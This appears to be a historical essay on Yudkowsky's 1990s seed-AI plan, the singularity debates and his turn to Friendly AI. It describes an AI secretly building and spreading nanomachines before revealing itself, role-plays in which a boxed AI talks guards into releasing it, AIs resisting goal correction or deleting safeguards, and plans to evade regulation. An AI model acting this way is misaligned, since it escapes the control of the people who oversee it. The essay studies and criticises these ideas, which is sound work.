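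By then Yudkowsky was objecting to the form of the debate. He wrote on 11 September that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to check. He said people could either argue about the dynamics of a specific AI, which was "an argument about real things", or go on "battling analogies", which would never resolve anything. Hanson said he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid a singularity that was "all things to all people". If Vinge could not or would not defend it, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky was asking about "Earth's Singularity", which he saw as an event Vinge had noticed rather than invented, and was not interested in Vinge's concept as such.

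On 17 September Hanson listed ten kinds of growth, from the evolution of the biosphere to the learning of particular computer programs, and asked which Yudkowsky would accept as relevant analogies. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied. He said he had written a design for an AI and did not need to reason from analogies, including those in favour of a singularity. He hypothesised that an intelligence about five times human would move very quickly to nanotechnology, and from there to billions of times human intelligence. He said that the good reasons for believing this were accessible only through technical knowledge, and that his theory could disprove other people's scenarios but could not yet prove his own.

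Hanson, who had technical knowledge, asked Yudkowsky for his argument. He wanted to know what "billions of times" meant, given that computers already beat people by about that much at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income it can earn, and dating the change by economic growth. He also wanted numbers for terms such as "rapidly" and "short time". Yudkowsky had said that many technologists agreed with him. Hanson asked why, if that was true, he could find no coherent analysis in favour of explosive growth that had been through editorial review. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, doubted that more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's description.

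Yudkowsky was right that how fast an AI improves depends on how it works, which cannot be learned from the growth of cities. But nobody had built a seed AI, so the "real things" he wanted to argue about were his own predictions. Having rejected every outside comparison, he needed another way to check those predictions, and he offered only his confidence in them. On 18 September he wrote that, with as much computing power as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

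### Warnings about religion

Critics of the singularity often compare it to the Christian Rapture, and transhumanists made similar comparisons early on. Max More wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and that its appeal was a reason to examine it critically. The science fiction writer David Brin counted it among many faiths in transcendence through knowledge, including Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics and the enthusiasm for space colonies. He noted that people who hold such faiths often feel contempt for their society, especially bright people whom it has treated unkindly. Brin still said he believed in a coming singularity, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He was thinking of weapons of mass destruction. That danger is a reason to hope for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one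 will happen.

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the subject, called it a "profoundly suspect suggestion" that people had heard before in prophecies of the end times. He regretted that the dates fell so close to those of the superstitious. He thought people should think hard about the subject and debate it publicly instead of revering it.

Sandberg gave the most practical warning, which both Broderick and Hanson quoted. He distinguished three versions of the singularity: a point where progress starts to slow down, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and a "Transcension" in which people become something unknowable. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because discussions of it tend to end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might end a discussion by appealing to the will of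 God. The idea also encourages people to see the event as destiny and themselves as helpless. Sandberg's warning is close to Bostrom's complaint about unpredictability, and it applies even if superintelligence is coming, since people who feel helpless will not prepare for it.

Yudkowsky called the final stage "Techno-Rapture" and wrote that the Singularity happens to every intelligent race that does not die out first. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this but distrusted the feeling. He observed that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true. On 18 September Yudkowsky posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to each man in the terms of his own profession and nobody changes his mind.

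### What the list left open

The parody was a little unfair. Vinge had made concessions on unknowability, and the participants now had separate names for claims they had been conflating. Hanson also came close to the modest result he had said he would settle for, because Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff first and supported it with little beyond analogy. But the lack of a stronger argument did not refute the idea. Nobody on the list could show how fast the difficulty of improving an AI would rise, and they had nothing to measure because no AI could do research yet.

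In their opening comments, Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave incompatible answers about what a superintelligence would want, but the participants spent far more time on how quickly it would arrive. Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the debate over speed in 2008. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) printed eight of the thirteen comments from 1998. It includes Hanson's and More's objections but omits Yudkowsky's comment, which made the boldest case for a hard takeoff.

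## Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI, 1996 to 2001

In November 1996 Yudkowsky put an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* on the web and announced it to the Extropian list in a post called *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay is the source of the calculation that Hanson criticised in 1998, in which AIs double their own speed at shorter and shorter intervals. Yudkowsky wanted to convey how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be, and he offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. By 1999 he had what he believed was the first complete plan for doing so.

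### The four-year sum

The essay reaches this conclusion by restating Moore's law twice. First, because engineers do the work behind each doubling, it is more accurate to say that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Second, if the engineers are AIs running on the computers they improve, speed doubles every two years of the AIs' subjective time. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.

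The intervals therefore halve each time, starting from two years, and add up to four. If a doubling finishes *t* years after the start, the AIs are then running 4/(4 − *t*) times as fast as they began. That is four times as fast after three years, eight times after three and a half, and infinitely fast at four. The sum needs several assumptions:

- Thinking is the only thing that takes time. After twenty doublings the next one has to take about a minute, and someone has to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that minute.
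- Every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes half as much again as the last, the series adds up to eight years. If each takes twice as much, speed doubles every two years forever, which is ordinary Moore's law.
- As soon as the AIs reach human level, they replace the whole research staff of the chip industry. A single AI as good as one engineer would hardly affect the pace.
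- Physics sets no maximum speed.

The argument doesn't depend on the assumption about physics, since ten doublings would be enough to make the AIs about a thousand times faster. But the tenth doubling would already have to happen in less than a day and a half, so the assumption that only thinking takes time is necessary.

The essay also gives a date, 2021. In a passage that the blogger Laurel Papworth quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), Yudkowsky derives it from current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and adds that he would like to do it sooner. The forecast is about hardware and doesn't explain where the software would come from, a problem he worked on for the next few years.

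### A mind with many parts

In the 1998 debate, More questioned the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Yudkowsky responded by listing the features of an AI that would settle the matter, then decided to make the list a separate page. He posted it on 7 September 1998 as *Coding a Transhuman AI*, half finished and already 210 kilobytes long. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", with "Power" meaning a superintelligence. Yudkowsky declared that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" when he released a second version in May 2000.

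His model was Eurisko, Lenat's program from the previous generation of AI research. Eurisko used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", and could apply heuristics to other heuristics to improve them. Such a program might find, for example, that it does better by investigating cases close to the extremes. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) calls Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI and credits it with promising results in areas from game-playing to circuit design. Yudkowsky also considered it the only attempt anyone had made at an actual mind, which he found comforting because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain.

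Eurisko was a weak precedent, though. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it could not program itself to handle new subjects and had got stuck at that point. He later conceded that its results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. Lenat had not released the source code, so other programmers could not run it to check the results.

Yudkowsky thought AI needed a new architecture, or overall design, more than it needed faster hardware or more knowledge. He set out his reasons most fully in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a paper for a book on general AI. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope of explaining intelligence with one simple principle, as physicists explain motion with equations. He thought of a mind as a system of specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body. He argued that a program lacking most of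 these parts won't become intelligent on a faster computer, just as a body can't function without a heart. He also thought that knowing brains are made of neurons helps little in building a mind, just as knowing bicycles are made of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to build a bicycle.

Yudkowsky may well have been right that intelligence has many parts, but that doesn't mean people have to design them. Evolution produced the parts of the human mind without designing anything. Yudkowsky also wrote, as faint praise, that neural networks could learn any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". Roughly, this means any problem where small changes lead steadily towards a better answer, if the computer is fast enough. Computing power then grew enormously, and such problems turned out to include writing essays and computer programs.

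### From a programming language to Elisson

Yudkowsky worked backwards from the finished seed AI, asking what would have to exist just before it. The resulting plan has fourteen stages and begins with a new programming language called Flare.

Flare was meant to make programs easy for other programs to read and change. It would store a program, its data and ideally its current state in XML, a general format for labelled text. The Singularity Institute (2001) called the language "annotative" because a programmer could add new labels to any part of a program without breaking the rest. An AI could use these labels to record what it had noticed about a piece of code.

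The AI would grow out of a system called Aicore, built from "domdules", short for domain modules. Each domdule would represent one subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts serve a goal, and invent designs that reach a goal. A company might write a domdule for cash flow, and Aicore would supply the general skills of planning and prediction.

The most important domdule was the one for source code. People have a visual cortex but nothing similar for code, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to place every pixel separately. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive programs directly.

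| Stage | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Flare Zero | Provide 50–80% of the language's intended functions |
| Aicore One | Reason about subjects using hand-written domdules, and improve itself about as much as Eurisko did |
| Flare Two | Build Aicore into the language, so that the language has some common sense |
| Aicore Two | Let AIs around the world exchange heuristics and domdules |
| Self-optimising compiler | Translate any program, including its own, between Flare and machine code, and make it faster |
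| Aicore Three | Learn how to connect its own domdules and improve parts of its own code |
| Elisson | Redesign its whole mind |

Yudkowsky did not expect a small group to pay for all this. He pointed out that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would want an AI that made software cheaper to write and debug. Volunteers would help develop the core as open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. He thought a small team could start with about $100,000, and that the Institute would definitely reach the Singularity with between $100 million and $1 billion.

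At the self-optimising compiler stage, the AI would improve its own program. A compiler turns the code that people write into the machine code that a computer runs. An AI that could translate in both directions could understand every part of its own program and rewrite it to run faster. But running faster would not necessarily make the AI cleverer. A self-optimising compiler can run again on its own improved code, but it looks for the same kinds of improvement each time and soon runs out of them. Yudkowsky recognised this problem and expected the compiler stage to produce a superbly optimised design, but not a new kind of design.

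Elisson was supposed to solve it. Its programmers would explain everything to it, from individual lines of code to the reasoning behind the architecture, and give it the goal of thinking better. Then, Yudkowsky wrote, "We will add the spark of creativity". He wrote a good deal in the plan about XML and software patents, but very little about how to add this spark. His one argument was that a mind could in theory find any innovation by searching through all possible designs, so a self-modifying mind that understands searching should be able to innovate in practice. That doesn't follow, because there are far too many possible designs to search without already having a good sense of where to look.

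### Whether the AI would stop at human level

Even if Elisson worked, it might only become about as clever as a person. When a subscriber to the Extropian list suggested in 1996 that intelligence might level off at some universal point, Yudkowsky replied that enough computing power would let a mind take in the whole of human knowledge at a glance, as people take in a picture. Yudkowsky (1998) answered More's comment more carefully in *Singularity Analysis*, repeatedly admitting that More could be right and even improving on his argument. He observed that all humans are about equally intelligent, which might mean that evolution ran into an obstacle at that level. If so, human level is a reasonable guess for where AIs will get stuck too.

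His case against this, which he completed in the 1999 plan, has four steps:

1. An AI with every human ability would already be ahead of humans, because it would also have the abilities of a computer.
2. Evolution did not improve the human brain by using human intelligence, so whatever stopped evolution need not stop an AI that improves itself.
3. The Cro-Magnons were better computer programmers than the Neanderthals, so programming ability should rise sharply at around human level.
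4. An AI that reaches this level can therefore redesign itself, become more intelligent and do it again, so it should pass human level quickly.

Yudkowsky illustrated the first step with Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. A combination of the two could wonder where to put a queen and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. The example is convincing if the AI has every human ability. But an AI might match people overall by being much better at some things and worse at others. Checking code quickly will not make up for lacking the judgement to choose a promising research idea.

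The second step is the strongest. Genes direct how a person's brain is wired, and that process doesn't improve when the person becomes cleverer. Yudkowsky also thought bigger brains had not been worth the extra food, since the brain already uses about 20% of the body's energy. An AI can simply use more computers.

*Levels of Organization* adds other advantages for machine minds, especially when they improve themselves. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second. People can't observe most of their own thinking. They remember a birthday party, for example, but not how the brain stored the memory. Evolution also can't plan. If an eye needed five new genes, each present in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would have all five, so natural selection could rarely favour the complete eye, whereas a designer can add all five parts at once.

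These are good reasons to doubt that AIs will stop at exactly the human level, but they don't rule out AIs stopping somewhere else, such as at the sticking point below human level that Yudkowsky expected. He called the point where the AI breaks through the "Transcend Point". He thought the sticking point would be the last obstacle, but said that this was "just a guess".

The third step is the weakest. Yudkowsky calls it a "historical fact", but no Neanderthal had the chance to write a program, and no Cro-Magnon wrote one either. Their descendants had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone did, and they needed writing, mathematics and electronics first. So skill at programming depends on what a civilisation has learned as well as on individual intelligence. An AI could benefit from that knowledge by reading it, but there is no reason the benefit should suddenly jump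 at human level.

The conclusion also needs the premise missing from Good's paragraph, about how much each gain in intelligence helps with the next. Yudkowsky stated a version of this premise but could not support it with figures, and he did not estimate how long one round of improvement would take. Computer science may also set limits, which Yampolskiy later analysed in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Yudkowsky wrote that if the AI did stay at human level, his group would probably have to grit their teeth, announce it to the public and hope for the best.

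### The night of the Last Program

The plan describes what would happen if Elisson succeeded. During testing, the program rewrites itself, shows flashes of intelligence and then reaches the limits of its hardware. If the Institute doesn't own a good enough computer, it quietly rents the best one available for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars, and runs what Yudkowsky called the Last Program.

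In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI passes human level and takes over leadership of the project. It works out how to build molecular machines, using a small basement laboratory that the Institute has bought in advance, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Yudkowsky expected this to take a couple of days, or at least a couple of hours and at most a couple of weeks. The machines then copy themselves and spread around the world in secret. Within perhaps a few more hours, there are enough of them to disable nuclear weapons, stop riots and end the deaths of 150,000 people a day, and the AI can reveal itself.

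Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was no expert on nanotechnology and could be "totally off base". A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than human chemists do, but he gave no reason to think it would need so few. The scene also depends on the AI being friendly, because by the time the public heard of it, nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky had earlier trusted any superintelligence to act ethically. The 1999 plan does call for a safe goal system, but his nightmare was that the Institute's board would lose its nerve at the last minute, or interfere with the design by demanding something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

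He therefore asked who should decide how to program the AI, and answered "Well, me, of course." More generally, he thought the decision should go to whoever knew the most about it. He rejected a vote, even one by the whole planet, because he considered the choices engineering questions. Engineers are the right people to ask whether a goal system will work as intended, but they have no special authority on what six billion other people should want from it.

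### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and preferred 2005, although he expected AI in 2020 if trends continued. He wanted it sooner because he put the midpoint of his estimate for nanotechnology at about 2010, and he expected countries to use nanotechnology in a war that might kill everyone. He argued that nanotechnological weapons lack the built-in limitations that discourage the use of nuclear weapons. He thought AI could arrive ten years early because money can speed up software research more easily than, for example, research on copying human minds into computers, which he did not expect until 2040.

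The schedule was optimistic. It allowed four years for Flare and the first Aicore to gain a substantial number of users, which left six years for everything else, including the self-optimising compiler and Elisson. Yudkowsky called all his development times "wild guesses". In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested designing survival stations in space and a crude seed AI that would run on the far more powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible.

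His fear of nanotechnology shaped the rest of the plan. He did not think humanity could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". Every month spent checking the AI's goals is dangerous if a world war is ten years away, but otherwise haste is the greater danger. Nobody had built the self-copying molecular machines he feared by 2010, and nobody has since. His plan would also have created these machines as early as possible and given them to an AI that nobody had tested at that level of intelligence.

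Regulation was another source of delay. Yudkowsky wanted his group to oppose any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if that failed. He wanted the developers to keep copies of their work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. The software should also let them switch to anonymous, encrypted development in case they had to go underground. He had already dropped the idea of running the AI on volunteers' computers across the Internet, partly because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters. Ideally, nobody outside a technophile minority would pay attention until it was over, but he doubted that this would work. His rules about honesty allowed introductory articles to leave out the more shocking ideas, but not to contradict them.

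A ban in one country might have done little except move the project abroad, but that is an argument only against bans that other countries don't share. Yudkowsky made the broader claim that suppressing any technology "only inflicts more damage". He did not consider whether regulators might notice a mistake that the engineers had missed.

### What became of the plan

The plan was largely obsolete within a year or so. After Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note saying that a better understanding of seed AI might make the project much cheaper. A small private team would now build the AI in three stages, without open-source volunteers and perhaps without an AI industry.

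*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001), posted in August of that year, gives an idea of how far there was to go. The first milestone was for the parts of the AI to work separately. The second was for them to produce one "choreographed" thought that the programmers had worked out in advance. The programmers would then write the concept of "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and try to get the AI to form it again. Much later, the AI might learn to play tic-tac-toe. Yet Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff could conceivably begin even in the first of the three stages. He knew of many abilities that should be sufficient for one, but not which were necessary, so he insisted on having the safety features of his new *Creating Friendly AI* in place early.

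By then Flare had a separate team. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) reported in July that the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin would lead the project and that the Singularity Institute hoped to write the first line of code in late August. A contributor to the wiki for Tcl, another programming language, wrote that Flare "never got any love from anyone, and then it died". The Institute cancelled the project in 2003, and Yudkowsky never built Elisson.

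Yudkowsky had called source code the natural domain of AI, and programming is now one of the things neural networks do best. But they learned it from examples people had written, and no one had to design a codic cortex.

This difference affects how fast an AI could improve itself. Elisson would have had an explanation of each of its parts and could have edited any of them directly. A trained network consists mostly of billions of numbers set by training, and even its developers understand only a little of what those numbers do. To make a substantially better network, developers usually train a new one, which can take months and many chips. A network that is good at research can suggest a better training method, but it still has to wait for the training to finish.

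The vocabulary has changed with the technology. *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, stays close to his original idea of a program that rewrites its own source code without human help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites his 2001 work for the term "recursive self-improvement", but applies it even to cases where people still do almost all of the work.

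## The Singularity Institute's turn from speed to safety

In August 1999 Yudkowsky assured the Extropian list that the Singularity would be over "before anyone has time to panic". On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

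Making AI "Friendly" was at first a precaution. Within about three years it had become the main problem to solve, and Yudkowsky had decided that the AI he had planned in the 1990s would have wiped out humanity.

### Why safety had seemed unnecessary

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his own mistakes. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs his argument from 1997 that building a superintelligence must be the right thing to do:

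1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, all outcomes are equally good, so that possibility has no bearing on what anyone should do.
2. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
3. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years. The problem is probably too hard for humans, so people need a superintelligence to solve it.
4. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity is claiming either that this would be right, for no apparent reason, or that nothing is right, in which case they have no grounds for objecting.

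The argument overlooks the possibility that a superintelligence might work out what is right and not care. Yudkowsky had assumed that a moral truth would compel any mind that understood it. Bostrom questioned this on the Extropian list in December 1998. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he wanted programmers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer".

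Yudkowsky had good reason to worry about Bostrom's proposal. If programmers defined "human" too rigidly and ordered an AI to keep humans alive, the AI might do so for trillions of years while forbidding them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. He argued that any error in the original goals would either cancel out or grow as the AI improved, and he hoped that errors would cancel out in an AI that looked for correct answers instead of obeying a fixed list. He kept this distrust of fixed goals in his later designs, long after he had given up the idea that a superintelligence would be moral on its own.

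Yudkowsky began to give it up because of what seemed a minor flaw. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls realising in 2000 that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. They would have reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish. He also thought of Atkins, who was paying for the Institute and would presumably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helped him out of altruism should not have cause to regret it. So he started working out how to write a fallback morality into an AI in case it found none by itself, which meant treating morality for the first time as something a programmer must specify.

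### Goals that an AI can correct

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document almost as long as a book, used "Friendly AI" to mean that any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans acts in ways that benefit humans and don't harm them. Yudkowsky ruled out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail as the AI improved.

He divided the work into three problems. The AI has to make the right decisions, it has to be able to learn what is right, and it has to want to learn. He thought the first two resembled ordinary AI problems and only the third, which he called the problem of structure, was unique to Friendly AI.

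An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop its programmers from changing that goal, since after the change it would do less to achieve the old one. Yudkowsky's solution was to make the AI uncertain about its goals. It would aim at "Friendliness", which it would understand only in part, and treat whatever its programmers told it as evidence of what Friendliness is, so a correction would help it do what it was already trying to do.

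Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who types that the AI has been "Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. The AI can learn from the correction that her keystrokes are imperfect evidence of what she meant. Later it should learn that her intentions can also be mistaken, and eventually that the programmers may have designed its whole goal system badly.

The arrangement becomes less secure once the AI can predict everything the programmers might tell it, so that their actual words give it no new information. Yudkowsky called this point the Bayesian Boundary. Beyond it, he expected a Friendly AI to do whatever the programmers would have told it to do for valid reasons. But the AI would also judge which reasons are valid, and by then the programmers could hardly correct a mistake in that judgement.

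### Cautious forecasts and cautious designs

How sturdy the goal system has to be depends on what the AI might go through. Yudkowsky argued that people who forecast technology and people who design it should make opposite assumptions about this, and he put them side by side in a table:

| Subject | Cautious assumption in forecasting | Cautious assumption in design |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and dependent on human help or work in the physical world | Fast and self-directed, perhaps with no human input |
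| Where it can start | Near human-level intelligence | In a self-modifying system without general intelligence |
| Takeoff | Months or years to pass human level | Hours or weeks to superintelligence |
| What the AI's goals must survive | Minor changes in its intelligence and outlook | Drastic changes in both |
| Power | The AI needs human cooperation, whatever its goals | The AI has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
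| Mistakes | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must pass human level without one unrecoverable error |

He explained the difference with a toll bridge. A cautious revenue estimate assumes half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many as expected will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Someone who doubts a hard takeoff will happen can therefore still agree that designers should prepare for one.

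Yudkowsky also argued that designers should consider how much is at stake as well as what is probable. An AI that controls a city's traffic can endanger a few million people, while one with advanced nanotechnology can endanger all six billion. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second deserves as much weight as the certainty of the first. He did not accept such arithmetic strictly, but he thought it showed why the stakes matter.

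He also said he believed the sudden scenario was the most likely one. The bridge argument supports the table's right-hand column only as a set of precautions, though it is easy to misread the table as support for his forecast too. He based the forecast on his separate case for recursive self-improvement, so accepting the precautions gives a reader no extra reason to accept the forecast.

A second table includes assumptions that fit his own forecast less well. He treated many AIs with different goals as the cautious assumption and a single AI as the incautious one, since one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. Yet his default scenario was a single seed AI. He also considered it incautious to rely on the AI being a neural network that can't inspect or rewrite itself. Present-day AI is closer to this easier case, but it also partly fits one of his harder cases, in which the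 AI's thinking is opaque and the AI could probably hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried.

### The problems that follow

If an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, its goals have to survive every redesign. Putting a safeguard in the code isn't enough, because an AI that doesn't know what the safeguard is for might mistake it for a bug and remove it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to understand the reasons for its goals and agree with them. He also wanted Friendliness to survive faulty hardware and programming errors, because a goal system that couldn't withstand those would probably not survive a change in the AI's whole way of thinking.

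The AI's makers would also have to succeed on the first attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky considered an unfriendly AI above human level a total loss for humanity, after which nobody could try again. The makers could still make any number of mistakes they could recover from. A slow takeoff would make the requirement easier to meet, because developers could see what went wrong in weaker systems and fix it, although a method that works on a weak AI may still fail on one that can overpower them.

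Yudkowsky's example was Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program, which he had once taken as a model. He thought Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk when he first switched it on, because nobody had run such a system before. Nothing prevented a hard takeoff except that it turned out to be impossible. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They reportedly put the chance at three in a million, and some later wrote a paper showing that it could not happen. Yudkowsky found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk with Eurisko.

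The assumption about power creates a further problem. People can often rely on a selfish trading partner because both sides lose if the deal breaks down. An AI that can make everything it needs loses nothing if it stops cooperating, so its goals are the only protection people have. Yudkowsky did not want to depend on containment either. He wrote that an unfriendly AI above human level would probably be a total loss even if its makers locked it in a basement with a text terminal and no Internet connection. From 2002 he ran role-plays in which he played a confined AI and persuaded some of the people playing its guards to release it.

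### When caution makes the problem impossible

Yudkowsky acknowledged that designers using his method can make their assumptions "so conservative that the problem becomes impossible". Two rows of the table together come close to this. Self-improvement might take off in a system without general intelligence, and the system's goals must then survive drastic changes. But a program that doesn't understand what a person is can't have a goal about people, so it has no such goal to preserve. Yudkowsky said he was not sure that any amount of programming or training would help if the first system was stupid enough.

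He did have a makeshift remedy, which he called controlled ascent. The program would count its own improvements, such as each new or better rule of thumb. If it normally makes 1,000 a day, it should stop trying to improve and alert the programmers once it has made 50,000 without their approval. If the count still reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. The program has to check the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

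The counter can miss a few very large improvements, and it works only while the AI is too simple to notice and remove it. A more advanced AI would need to agree that growing without supervision might make it unfriendly. Yudkowsky was "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" about holding an AI at this point, but he thought every self-improving program should have the feature.

This precaution is sensible, but it departs from the worst case by assuming that a takeoff gives some warning and that people can act on it in time. To decide which safety methods are worth developing, designers therefore need some forecast of how much warning people would get.

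Yudkowsky also answered that extra safety might take little extra work. He advised designers not to give up too soon and to "oversolve" the problem, since anyone who expects to win narrowly will probably lose. He predicted that Friendliness would take less than a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would hardly fall behind a careless one.

He saw an exception if computers became so powerful that developers could evolve an AI by trial and error without understanding it. Friendliness would then take up most of the work, so a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred. He also argued that faster computers make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier to work out, so there was no point in putting off research on it.

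The bridge argument is strong if designing for the worst case is easy. If it is very difficult or impossible, builders have other options, such as limiting the weight of trucks or keeping the bridge closed. The equivalent for AI would be to limit how capable a system anyone builds until people know how to make it safe. In 2001, Yudkowsky opposed both regulation and giving up the technology, which left him few alternatives if the design problem proved too hard.

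### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

If the first superintelligence will have almost absolute power, its makers have to consider how it should use that power. Yudkowsky hoped that the seed AI would become a "Transition Guide" that would safely develop nanotechnology and later technologies, then use them to help humanity through the Singularity.

He thought the Guide would probably become or create a "Sysop", short for system operator. A Sysop would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space and make harming someone without their consent as impossible as breaking a law of physics. People could otherwise do as they liked. In his sketch, each person could take a six-billionth of the Solar System, live as a mind in a computer, or stay on Earth.

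Yudkowsky gave two arguments against a future with many independent powers. If every new superintelligence ruled its own territory, eventually one would be an aggressor and seize everything the others weren't defending. If their defences were perfect, the ruler of one territory could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could stop it.

An obvious objection to a Sysop is that nobody should have so much power. Yudkowsky answered that people abuse power because evolution made them that way, and an AI need not share the tendency. He may be right, but an AI with slightly wrong goals could do as much harm as a corrupt one, and nobody would be strong enough to correct a Sysop. He wanted a Friendly AI to work out whether a Sysop was a good idea, and possibly decide against it, rather than have programmers build in the scenario. That leaves even more to the AI's judgement, so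 getting its goals right matters even more.

### SL4

People discussed many of these ideas on SL4, a mailing list that began on 6 February 2000, a few months before the Institute was founded. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how strange a future people can contemplate without alarm. SL4 was the first community organised around making a self-improving AI safe, whereas the Singularitarian list had aimed to bring about superintelligence quickly. SL4's members also discussed transhumanism and other threats to humanity's survival.

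Most of them assumed that people could affect the outcome. In June 2002 Goertzel told the list that Kurzweil was helping the public understand the Singularity, partly to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) disagreed in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, saying that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the Singularity and had met every suggestion of influencing it with "blank incomprehension".

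In *HUMOR*, a joke post to the list, Yudkowsky (2003) gave a table for a role-playing game in which players who badly fail at building a Friendly AI roll three ten-sided dice to find out what happens. He thought the accompanying rules helped illustrate some serious points about strategy.

### "I'm not ready"

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer relied on a superintelligence to discover morality. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would use an objective morality if he could find one, but that the design didn't depend on it. But he still meant to start programming as soon as the Institute had the money, and he still saw other technologies as a reason to hurry. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in 1999 he put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at 70% or more.

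According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of his 2008 essays, a science fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. He had been treating human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. The story involved a physical effect that was neither, but that also forced events towards a particular outcome. Comparing the three, he saw that each was an "optimization process", which steers the future into a small part of the range of possible outcomes.

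If intelligence is a process of this kind, it can steer towards any outcome, even Bostrom's park benches. An AI that predicts the results of its actions and picks the action that scores highest can do this with any scoring rule. Yudkowsky then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that, to the extent it was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

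*Creating Friendly AI* had treated a safe design as a precaution. Yudkowsky now thought the unsafe one would definitely have killed everyone, a realisation he dates to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He had argued for going ahead at full speed despite the risk of a basic mistake, but he came to see that a good argument for taking a risk doesn't stop it from killing you. He decided to stop and say "I'm not ready", although he knew that AI researchers had little respect for anyone who wasn't writing code.

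People tend to tidy up accounts of their own conversions, and Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the years and even the order of events. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the final realisation to 2003. But his 1998 message to Bostrom and the 2001 document confirm the general direction, as do the Institute's next actions. It cancelled Flare in 2003. In April of that year, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed bright programmers, and he planned a book on rationality to attract them.

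Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, criticised the new strategy in a comment on the 2008 essay. He thought anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than powerful AI would take to build, so somebody else would probably build it first. Yudkowsky replied that research on Friendly AI was already research on AI, restricted to designs that might be stable. He wrote that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI", so nobody could add it afterwards.

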